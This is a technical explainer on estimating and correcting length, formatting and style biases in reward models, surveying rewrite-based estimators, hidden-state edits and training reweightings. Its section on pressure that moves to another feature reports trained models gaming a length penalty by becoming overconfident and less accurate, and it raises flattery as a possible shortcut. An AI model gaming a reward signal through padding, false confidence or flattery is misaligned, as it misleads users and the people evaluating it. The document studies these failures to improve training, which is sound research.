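Rewriting an answer twice cancels the changes that a language model makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. It doesn't cancel the effect of a fact that the model adds when it lengthens an answer and deletes when it shortens it. That fact's influence on the score is either an error in the estimate or part of the effect being measured, depending on what the analyst meant by "longer".

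### One instruction, several treatments

*RewardExplainer* has an example in which a user reports that a model used to be 68% accurate, that an update should bring it to around 70%, and that results vary by about 2 percentage points between runs. The user asks what to expect, and the basic answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The paper rewrites this answer in six ways that might raise its score without improving it. Four of them make it much longer:

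| Way of lengthening | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Padding | The 70% figure again, in other words |
| Repeating the context | A mention of the earlier 68% |
| Broadening the scope | A remark that precision and recall could also be considered |
| Quantifying uncertainty | A claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Nothing in the question supports the 80–90%, so the last rewrite adds an invented fact. None of the four includes what the user most needs to know, that a single run could easily land anywhere from 68% to 72%. Adding that would also make the answer longer, so "Make this answer longer" covers at least five treatments, and a reward model could respond differently to each. "Make this answer shorter" is just as vague, because the cut could remove a repetition or a caveat.

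Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable, and cite Hernán's *Does Water Kill?* (2016). Whether a drink of fresh water kills depends on details the question leaves out, such as whether the water comes from the Broad Street pump, which spread cholera in London in 1854. Hernán recommends specifying the treatment until no meaningful vagueness remains.

Total cholesterol poses a similar problem. It is a sum of different kinds of cholesterol, some worse for the heart than others, so two treatments that raise the total equally can have different effects. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a rule, adopted by several philosophers and statisticians, that a variable should be studied as a cause only if there is a well-defined way to intervene on it. Length fails this test just as total cholesterol does, because a response can be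 lengthened by adding either content or padding.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl rejects the rule, arguing that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate the cause, and that manipulation is only a convenient way to study them. The disagreement matters less for reward models than for medicine, because two instructions that produce the same text must also produce the same score. The analyst can remove much of the ambiguity by describing the two texts being compared, for example "the same claims in 100 words and in 150", instead of naming an attribute such as length.

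### What rewriting twice leaves in

The content-and-padding example shows how large the error can be. A unit of 50 words adds 1.0 to the score if it is useful content and 0.2 if it is padding. Suppose an answer has 100 words of content and typos that cost it 0.5, so it scores 1.5. A language model told to lengthen it corrects the typos and adds one unit of content and one of padding, which raises the score to 3.2. The RATE estimate then depends on what the model deletes when it shortens the answer again:

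| Deleted on the way back | Final length | Final score | RATE estimate | Estimate per 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 150 words | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Content and padding | 100 words | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Content only | 150 words | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For an analyst who wants the effect of padding, the correct estimate is 0.2 per 50 words. RATE excludes the value of the typo corrections in all three cases, but its estimate is correct only if the model keeps the new content.

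In terms of RATE's assumptions, let *r*₁ be the average contribution of off-target properties to the scores of texts rewritten to have the attribute, and *r*₀ their average contribution in texts rewritten to lack it. If the score is additive, the expected estimate is

$$E[\hat\tau_{\text{RATE}}] = \tau + (r_1 - r_0)$$

The proof that RATE is unbiased assumes that *r*₁ and *r*₀ are equal. When the model deletes both the content and the padding, *r*₁ is 1.5 (0.5 for the corrected typos and 1.0 for the content) and *r*₀ is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. Rewriting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.2.

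When the original answer is long, the first rewrite may delete a warning. A model given only the shortened text can't restore it, so the second rewrite may add padding or some other fact instead. RATE then compares two texts that both lack the warning, so its estimate no longer measures the effect of shortening the original answer.

Additivity can fail even when a language model makes exactly the same off-target changes in both directions. Suppose a reward model values lists mainly in well-written answers:

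| | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy answer | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Polished answer | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If 80% of the answers in a dataset are clumsy, the average effect of a list is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. But the language model polishes every answer it rewrites, so RATE compares 2.8 with 2.0 and estimates the effect as 0.8, more than three times the true average. Although 0.8 is wrong for the original dataset, it may be the more useful number if the reward model will mostly score polished answers during training.

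### Reading samples and comparing scores after a round trip

The simplest check is to read some of the rewrites, although Reber and colleagues warn that this works better for confirming the intended change than for detecting others. In one of their examples, a film reviewer writes, "I gave this movie a 2 instead of a 1", and calls it the worst movie. GPT-4o followed the instruction to change nothing but the sentiment, so its positive version calls it the best movie but keeps the rating of 2, which contradicts the praise. A drop in the score could then reflect this contradiction instead of the positive sentiment.

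Reber and colleagues also suggest changing the target attribute, changing it back, and comparing the scores of the results with those of the originals. If each rewrite changed only the target attribute, the second would restore the original and the distribution of scores would stay the same. When they had GPT-4o change the sentiment of answers from HH-RLHF and then change it back, the distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted, so GPT-4o must have made other changes.

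The opposite result would not show that the rewrites changed only what was intended. Content that lengthening adds and shortening removes has no effect on the final score. Without typos, the answer in the example would start at 2.0, rise to 3.2 and return to 2.0, but the RATE estimate would still include 1.0 for content. The round trip detects changes that persist, most of which RATE already cancels, but misses the reversed changes that bias the estimate.

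An analyst can change the mix of answers and check whether the estimate stays constant, as Reber and colleagues did with typos and sentiment, but this test can also miss unintended changes. If lengthening adds one fact to every answer and shortening removes it, the bias is the same in every mix, so the test would not detect it.

### Checking facts before and after

A more direct check is to list the claims in each text and compare the lists. For RATE, the analyst should mainly compare the two rewrites whose scores are subtracted, not the original and the first rewrite. If the longer version has more facts on average, the estimate includes the effect of those facts on the score. The lists should also record errors and caveats, since a rewrite can replace a true claim with a false one without changing the number of claims.

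An automatic check of overall quality is weak evidence that a rewrite changed only what was intended. To make training data, *RewardExplainer* had GPT-4o rewrite the worse answer in a pair so that it displayed a suspected bias, such as padding. A separate GPT-4o call then judged which answer was better in substance and whether each displayed the bias. For one reward model, only 775 of 3,000 pairs (500 for each of six biases) passed this check and a length limit. Some pairs failed for reasons unrelated to the rewriting, such as the better answer already displaying the bias. The check didn't compare rewrites with their originals, so a rewrite that added a fact could pass if it was still the worse answer in the pair.

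### Matched control rewrites

A control rewrite puts an answer through the same language model as the attribute rewrite, but leaves the target attribute unchanged. Subtracting its effect removes the changes that come from rewriting itself. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses matched controls for verbosity and for emoji and exclamation marks. The reward model's last layer calculates the score from a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. *BiasReducer* takes the change in *h* caused by the attribute rewrite and subtracts the change caused by the control rewrite.

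The last layer computes a weighted sum, *R* = *w*·*h* + *b*, so the same subtraction applies to the scores:

$$w \cdot \left[(h_{\text{attribute}} - h_{\text{original}}) - (h_{\text{control}} - h_{\text{original}})\right] = R_{\text{attribute}} - R_{\text{control}}$$

This compares two rewritten texts, as RATE does, and leaves out the original. Because the control never passes through a version with the opposite attribute, it is less likely than a rewrite of a rewrite to lose a warning.

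An ordinary control doesn't account for the effect of facts added along with the attribute. In the example, a control rewrite would correct the typos and score 2.0, and the difference from the lengthened answer would still be 1.2. The analyst needs a control with the same facts as the lengthened answer. A control with all three units of content and no padding would score 3.0, giving the correct difference of 0.2. Kapur and colleagues' experiment with photograph descriptions did the reverse, keeping length similar and varying the information.

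Liu and colleagues use plain expansions and contractions, without a matched control for length, but they do check that lengthening and shortening cause roughly symmetric changes. Asymmetry would reveal a problem, but the changes would also look symmetric if the model added facts and then removed them.

The purpose of BiasReducer is to edit a reward model, not to estimate effects. Liu and colleagues train an encoder with one coordinate for each of seven attributes, using natural differences between answers and, for all attributes except hedging, rewrites. Another coordinate absorbs changes common to all the rewrites. For each attribute, they find the direction *C* in the hidden state that varies with its coordinate, then reduce the last layer's weight in that direction:

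$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Setting λ = 1 removes the score's linear correlation with the coordinate. The chosen λ is the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For each new dataset, the method selects up to four of these edits without using preference labels.

After the edits, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Arena votes. But Liu and colleagues selected the Arena votes so that the losing answer was always at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on them. The Arena result therefore shows that the edited models reward length and formatting less, but not that they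 still give content the same weight.

Supervising the coordinate for common rewriting changes made only a small difference. In the single-edit version of BiasReducer, training without this supervision reduced the average gains by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Two of the five reward models did better without it on all three tests.

### Local edits guided by evidence

Changing fewer words leaves less room for unintended changes. *RewardExplainer* starts with two answers and a proposed reason for the difference in their scores, such as "answers the question directly before giving context". A language model first checks whether the higher-scoring answer has this property and the lower-scoring one lacks it, and extracts up to five short phrases from each answer as evidence. *RewardExplainer* then uses a second prompt to request a minimal edit around those phrases. Under the prompt for adding a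 property, the model may not introduce new facts, examples or corrections, and must return nothing if a local edit is impossible.

The researchers tested the procedure on 50 pairs of answers, with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter. Two language models rated how well each rewrite changed the target and preserved the rest, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Type of rewrite | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
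| Ordinary instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Guided by evidence | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Ordinary instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by evidence | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Removal improved the most. The gap between adding and removing shrank from 1.4 to 0.3 points with one judge and from 1.0 to 0.3 with the other, which matters because RATE assumes that errors don't depend on whether a property is added or removed. But the procedure also rejects properties that don't clearly distinguish the two answers, so some of the improvement may come from easier cases. GPT-5-mini also rated its own rewrites.

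High ratings don't guarantee clean edits. The paper prints three examples in full, and all three additions changed something else:

| Target property | Score change when added | Other change | Score change when removed | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the source first | +1.20 | Corrects "system" to "systems" | −1.40 | None |
| Answers directly first | +2.73 | States the right answer clearly | −1.31 | Rewords and reorders the explanation |
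| Asks which kind of wave is meant | +2.47 | Deletes an irrelevant question about the moon | −0.31 | None |

In the middle example, a user asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer suggests that cattle have wings but can't naturally fly, and the edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The higher-scoring answer already said that cattle cannot fly, and removing the property mainly moved that statement to the end. Some of the 2.73 is therefore probably a reward for correctness. The last example has the largest imbalance, and its removal edit only deletes one sentence. However, the additions and removals start from different answers, so interactions with the rest of the text could also explain part of the gap.

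### Modeling the rest of the text

An analyst can avoid rewriting altogether by comparing existing texts and adjusting statistically for everything else in them. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide a text into a focal attribute *a*, such as the use of a list, and the non-focal remainder *c*. The isolated causal effect is the average difference in outcome between *a* = 1 and *a* = 0 when the remainder has the same distribution in both cases:

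$$\tau^* = E_{c \sim P^*}[Y(1, c) - Y(0, c)]$$

The analyst chooses the distribution *P*\*, for example that of all texts in the dataset. By contrast, the natural effect lets the remainder differ as it usually does, so for lists it includes whatever else is typical of answers with lists.

The estimator combines two models. An outcome model *g*(*a*, *c*) predicts the score from the attribute and the remainder, and a classifier predicts the probability *p*(*c*) that a text has the attribute, given its remainder. When *P*\* is the distribution of the dataset, the estimate is

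$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[g(1, c_i) - g(0, c_i)\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_i \left[Y_i - g(a_i, c_i)\right]$$

The weight γ is 1/*p*(*c*) for texts with the attribute and −1/(1 − *p*(*c*)) for texts without it. The first sum is the outcome model's estimate of the effect, and the second corrects that model's errors. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

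Neither model can use every detail of a text, so the analyst has to represent the remainder by something simpler, such as counts of word categories or an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text). Anything the representation leaves out can bias the result. Lin and colleagues measure the quality of a representation in two ways, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{Fidelity: } \sigma^2 = E[(Y - g(a, c))^2] \qquad \text{Overlap: } \nu^2 = E[\gamma^2]$$

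Fidelity is the outcome model's average squared error. Overlap worsens when the rest of the text almost determines the attribute, and a few texts then get very large weights. If the classifier gives a text a 2% chance of having a list and it has one, the outcome model's error on that text is multiplied by 50.

The two measures limit how far omitted information can move the estimate:

$$|\hat\tau - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

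This bound accounts for omitted information but not sampling error. The analyst chooses *C*_Y and *C*_D, which express how much the omitted information could improve the outcome model and the weights. The robustness value, |τ̂|/(σν), is the smallest product of *C*_Y and *C*_D at which the bound allows an effect of zero.

Suppose two representations both give an estimated effect of 0.4. With word categories, the classifier is 80% sure whether each text has a list, and with an embedding it is 95% sure:

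| Representation | σ² | ν² | σν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 0.64 | 6.25 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Embedding | 0.36 | 21.05 | 2.75 | 0.15 |

The embedding predicts scores better, but the loss of overlap outweighs the gain. But the robustness value isn't enough to determine which representation is better, because the embedding also omits less information, so smaller values of *C*_Y and *C*_D may be realistic for it.

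Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten word categories. They estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they added categories, fidelity improved, overlap worsened, and the estimates moved toward the true effects. Robustness values rose, so in this dataset the benefit of the extra information outweighed the loss of overlap.

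The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Every 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero. The MPNet embedding had far worse overlap than any other representation, and compressing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap and brought its estimate inside the trial's interval. Several estimates of ν² were negative, even though ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative. Lin and colleagues think noise caused these small negative values but warn that a negative estimate can indicate a severe lack of overlap.

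To judge how much omitted information would matter, the researchers left out relevant word categories, such as exercise. In another test, they masked drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss". With one of the best representations, the lower bound on the estimated effect stayed above zero each time.

When applied to a reward model, the method avoids the contamination that rewriting can introduce. No outside factor can confound the comparison if the analyst treats the prompt as part of the rest of the text. But the method is poorly suited to studying length. The overlap assumption fails when the rest of the text determines the attribute, and a complete description of an answer's words determines its length. The analyst therefore needs a representation that records an answer's claims but not its word count. Even that representation may predict length too well, because complete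 answers are usually long.

### A procedure for checking rewrites

An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of a style feature can combine these checks:

1. **Describe both texts.** State what must differ, by how much, and what must stay the same. For length, this could be "the same claims and caveats, with 50 more words of repetition".
2. **Make the smallest possible edit.** Use a program for bold text or emoji, and a local edit where a program can't do the job. If the whole answer needs rewriting, give the language model a list of claims that both versions must contain.
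3. **Write several instructions for the same attribute.** Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, make the general point that if interventions working by different mechanisms have similar results, the attribute they share is the likelier cause.
4. **Create the comparison texts.** Produce a rewrite, a rewrite of the rewrite, and a control with the same claims as the rewrite.
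5. **Compare the texts whose scores will be subtracted.** Count words, claims, caveats, errors and formatting marks in each, and have a person check a sample without knowing which version is which.
6. **Estimate the effect separately for additions and removals, and for clumsy and polished originals.** Divide estimates for length by the number of words that actually changed.
7. **Calculate how small an unnoticed change could explain the result.** If 50 extra words seem to add 0.2 and a new fact is worth 1.0, one extra fact in every fifth pair would account for the whole effect. A reader who checks ten pairs has an 11% chance of seeing none of these facts, and one who checks 30 has almost no chance of missing them all.

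Discarding failed rewrites makes the remaining pairs cleaner, but the estimate then applies only to answers the model can rewrite well. Analysts should therefore report how many pairs they discarded and what kinds of answers those pairs contained.

An estimate should not be trusted as the effect of the named attribute if any of these signs appear:

- The longer or more formatted versions contain more facts or fewer errors than the versions they are compared with.
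- The estimate changes sign or size substantially when the analyst rewords the instruction.
- A control with the same claims removes most of the effect.
- The effect appears in polished rewrites but not when a program makes the same edit to the originals.
- In a statistical adjustment, a few texts carry most of the weight or the estimate of ν² is negative.

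## Correcting a reward model without discarding useful signals

A trustworthy estimate shows how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute. To correct the reward model, someone also has to decide how strongly it should respond. Let τ be the measured effect of the attribute, τ\* the effect it ought to have, and *a*(*y*) the amount of it in answer *y*. The corrected score is

$$R'(y) = R(y) - (\tau - \tau^*)\,a(y)$$

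Suppose adding a list raises the score by 0.5, but readers who compare the same pairs of texts like lists only enough to justify an increase of 0.3. A developer who wants to match those readers subtracts 0.2 for a list. A developer who thinks lists should never matter sets τ\* to zero and subtracts the full 0.5. Measuring the reward model more precisely can't settle which developer is right. Asking more readers may not settle it either, because a developer can reasonably refuse to reward flattery even if readers enjoy it.

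Developers who correct for length often set τ\* to zero. Some mean that scores should have no correlation with length across a dataset, while others mean that length should not affect the scores of answers of the same quality.

### Zero correlation or invariance at equal quality

The two targets conflict when good answers to hard questions are longer. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and half the answers to each kind are correct. Correct answers to hard questions have 300 words, and all other answers have 100. An ideal reward model gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, regardless of length. The model's scores still have a correlation of 0.58 with length, because all the long answers are correct.

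To bring this correlation to zero, a developer has to subtract a third of a point for every 100 words:

| Answer to a hard question | Ideal score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 words | 0 | −0.33 |
| Correct, 300 words | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, 500 words | 1 | −0.67 |

The usual correct answer now scores only 0.33 higher than the wrong one, and a more detailed correct answer scores lower than the wrong one. The correction has added a length penalty to a reward model that previously neither rewarded nor penalized length.

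*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for conditional invariance, meaning that length doesn't affect the score when correctness is the same. The ideal reward model passes this test, but the corrected one doesn't. For many questions, though, holding only correctness fixed isn't enough. The bleach answers with and without the warning about poisonous gas are both correct, so a reward model that scored them equally would pass. The developer has to hold fixed everything that should count, including completeness, which is much harder to measure than the correctness of a math answer. Hu and colleagues' split of quality into desirability and information mass is one attempt at such a measure.

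Conditioning on correctness can also help when developers reward brevity directly. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training reasoning models to stop overthinking by giving them a bonus for short answers. Restricting the bonus to correct answers led to higher average accuracy and shorter answers than giving it to all answers. If wrong answers also earn the bonus, a short wrong answer can receive about as much reward as a long correct one.

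### Removing a learned length curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, pursue zero correlation without assuming that scores rise with length in a straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small second network then learns to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, the reward model continues training on human preferences with an extra penalty for scores that correlate with the prediction *r̂*:

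$$\text{Loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + |\rho(R, \hat r)|$$

The two networks train alternately, eight steps each, so the curve adjusts as the reward model changes. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases falling slightly. A straight-line correction would deduct too little from short answers or too much from long ones.

The researchers tested two reward models on human preferences, separating pairs in which people chose the longer answer from pairs in which they chose the shorter one:

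| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

People chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs. Judging from the accuracies, the ordinary Qwen reward model chose it in about 65% and the corrected one in about 57%, so the correction mostly removed a preference for length beyond what people showed. For Gemma, the rate fell from about 69% to about 54%, slightly below the human rate.

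Zhao and colleagues then had each reward model label 8,000 pairs and used the labels to train a language model. With Qwen, the correction shortened the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the win rate against the starting model from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the gain didn't depend on a statistical adjustment for length.

The method assumes that any part of the score that length predicts is bias, so, like style control, it can remove credit for useful content. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that the true correlation between length and score is zero, since people often rate thorough explanations higher and sometimes ask for long answers.

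### Teaching the reward model what should count

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that starts from the qualities that should matter, so developers don't need to list style features to suppress. A language model identifies these qualities, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version. For the mold question, a rewrite could delete the gas warning, and the reward model would learn to score the shorter answer lower.

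Crome also needs pairs in which only irrelevant properties differ. Rewriting an answer's style could change its substance, so the researchers instead attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. As replies to a question about train times, the bleach answers with and without the warning are equally useless. The label is a tie, and the loss for a difference Δ between the two scores is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

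This loss is smallest when Δ is zero.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8% with Gemma 2 9B comparing two answers at a time. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning, while ordinary chat stayed near 98%. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, Crome did better than the other reward models on 21 of 23 kinds of change. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's better in 21.9%; the rest were ties.

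Crome assumes that the true reward depends only on the qualities the language model lists, so that list determines what counts as valuable. If it omits clarity, a helpful layout gets no credit. The mathematical argument for the method also assumes that style is not an effect of substance, but a complete answer usually needs more words. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that style and substance can affect each other. Ties between useless answers don't directly train a reward model how to treat length in useful ones, so the reWordBench result is important evidence that some of the training's effect carries over.

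### Weighting examples and editing neurons

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original preference labels but change how much each pair counts in training. A program makes plainer versions of the winning answer by normalizing surface features such as formatting and stock phrases. Let *m* be the winner's lead over the losing answer and *m*′ the lead of the plainer version. The sensitivity *s* is the average size of *m* − *m*′, plus a penalty if plainer versions would lose. The weight of the pair is

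$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

If the winner leads by 0.8 and its plain version by 0.7, the pair has a weight of 0.9. If the plain version leads by only 0.1, the weight is 0.3, because surface features account for most of the lead. DynaCF recalculates the weights during training. Fixing them beforehand produced a worse reward model than ordinary training did, because an untrained model's sensitivities can't be used to predict which shortcuts it will learn.

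DynaCF assumes that the plain version has the same content and that presentation has no value of its own. It therefore also reduces the weight of pairs in which people preferred an answer because its layout made the steps easier to follow. The reward model still learns something from those pairs, so this error is milder than subtracting all credit for formatting.

A finished reward model can also be corrected without retraining. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the question. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set these neurons to their median values, *m*\*. The difference between two answers becomes

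$$R(y_1, m^*) - R(y_2, m^*)$$

CIRM fixes the values of chosen neurons to estimate a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator. It assumes that these neurons encode little besides style. But a neuron that tracks completeness would also correlate with length, and fixing its value would discard useful information.

RM-Bench tests both methods on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In its easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the incorrect one does:

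| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
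| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Local regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

DynaCF improved accuracy on hard pairs with almost no loss on easy ones, although a large gap remained. CIRM edited under 2% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX, and changed little in either model.

The last correction estimates the typical score of answers of about the same length and subtracts it from each answer's score. It changed FsfairX's bias from favoring elaborate answers to favoring plain ones. Overall accuracy was 71.3% before and after, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the change.

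Shinoda and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labeled by GRM. CIRM raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, with almost no change in answer length. A fixed length penalty made the answers 28% shorter and raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the raw rate to 40.2%. The better correction therefore depends on which win rate the developer wants to raise.

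### Reward models that penalize length

Corrections can overshoot in ordinary practice, as Fein and colleagues found with five reward models. The developers of the four newer ones had curated their training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. For each of a set of grade-school math problems, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B produce a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer with much more explanation. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, before and after a correction that the researchers devised:

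| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

All four newer reward models were less likely to recognize a correct answer when it was verbose, with accuracy falling by 25 percentage points in the worst case. Some of the penalty might be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes or confusing explanations, but the results suggest that training against verbosity can replace a bias toward verbose answers with a bias against them. Similarly, RATE's estimates suggested that NCSOFT's length-corrected reward model may penalize complexity.

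Like BiasReducer, the researchers' correction targets a direction in the reward model's hidden state, *h*. They average the difference in *h* between verbose and concise correct answers to the same question, scale it to a direction *p* of length 1, and remove that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Both answers in each pair are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness. The correction narrowed the gap for every reward model, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B on verbose answers was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The older reward model ended with almost no gap, but it scored below 50% on both kinds of answer. Its earlier success with verbose answers had come from a preference for length, so removing the bias left it unable to judge the math.

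Skywork-Llama-8B also shows why the choice of target matters. On RewardBench 2, its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length, although it penalized verbose answers in the math test. The correction raised the correlation to 0.31. A developer aiming for zero correlation would have lowered it instead and probably strengthened the penalty.

### Pressure that moves to another feature

A correction that achieves its target can still cause damage elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where training can no longer increase reward through one feature and does so through another. In their length-penalty experiment, answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels when training had no penalty, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The average gap between stated confidence and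 actual accuracy (expected calibration error) grew from 0.25 to 0.41. The size of the harm is uncertain because the researchers repeated each setting only four times, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

Hedging could explain the shift. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer made reward models about 23 percentage points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. Dropping such a phrase raises the original reward and reduces the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

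A length penalty could also encourage flattery. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, there was no significant increase in how often the model changed its answer when challenged, which is a different measure of sycophancy.

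A correlation across all questions can also hide a failure, because training compares answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues applied the local regression on length to five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average size of the overall correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual questions, all four newer models ended up favoring shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. On math problems, all five models favored longer answers, and the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

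Fein and colleagues' correction, which uses pairs of answers to the same question, did better. It reduced the average correlation within questions from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. On math problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Published evaluations rarely look for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting preference-based training and found none with enough evidence to rule it out. Twelve reported better results after training but didn't measure whether other unwanted features had changed.

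### Tests before and after a correction

Before changing the reward model, a developer should:

1. Decide what effect each attribute ought to have and which qualities must stay fixed, and collect human judgments on the same pairs that the reward model scores.
2. Estimate the attribute's effect with pairs that make the same claims, and calculate correlations within questions as well as across them.
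3. Record accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.
4. Train a language model with the uncorrected reward and record its accuracy, length, stated confidence, sycophancy and formatting.

After the change, the developer should:

1. Repeat the measurements on new questions from a different source, and look for short wrong answers that now beat long correct ones.
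2. Delete a necessary warning or step from good answers and check that their scores still fall.
3. Compare the spread of scores before and after. Halving every difference leaves the ranking unchanged but affects training as much as doubling β, the setting that holds the language model near its starting point.
4. Train with the corrected reward from at least two different starting models, and measure the same features as before. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward model.

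If quality falls, the developer can repeat the training with the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its full strength. An improvement at any of these strengths means the full correction was too strong. If none of them improves quality, the correction is probably removing useful information.
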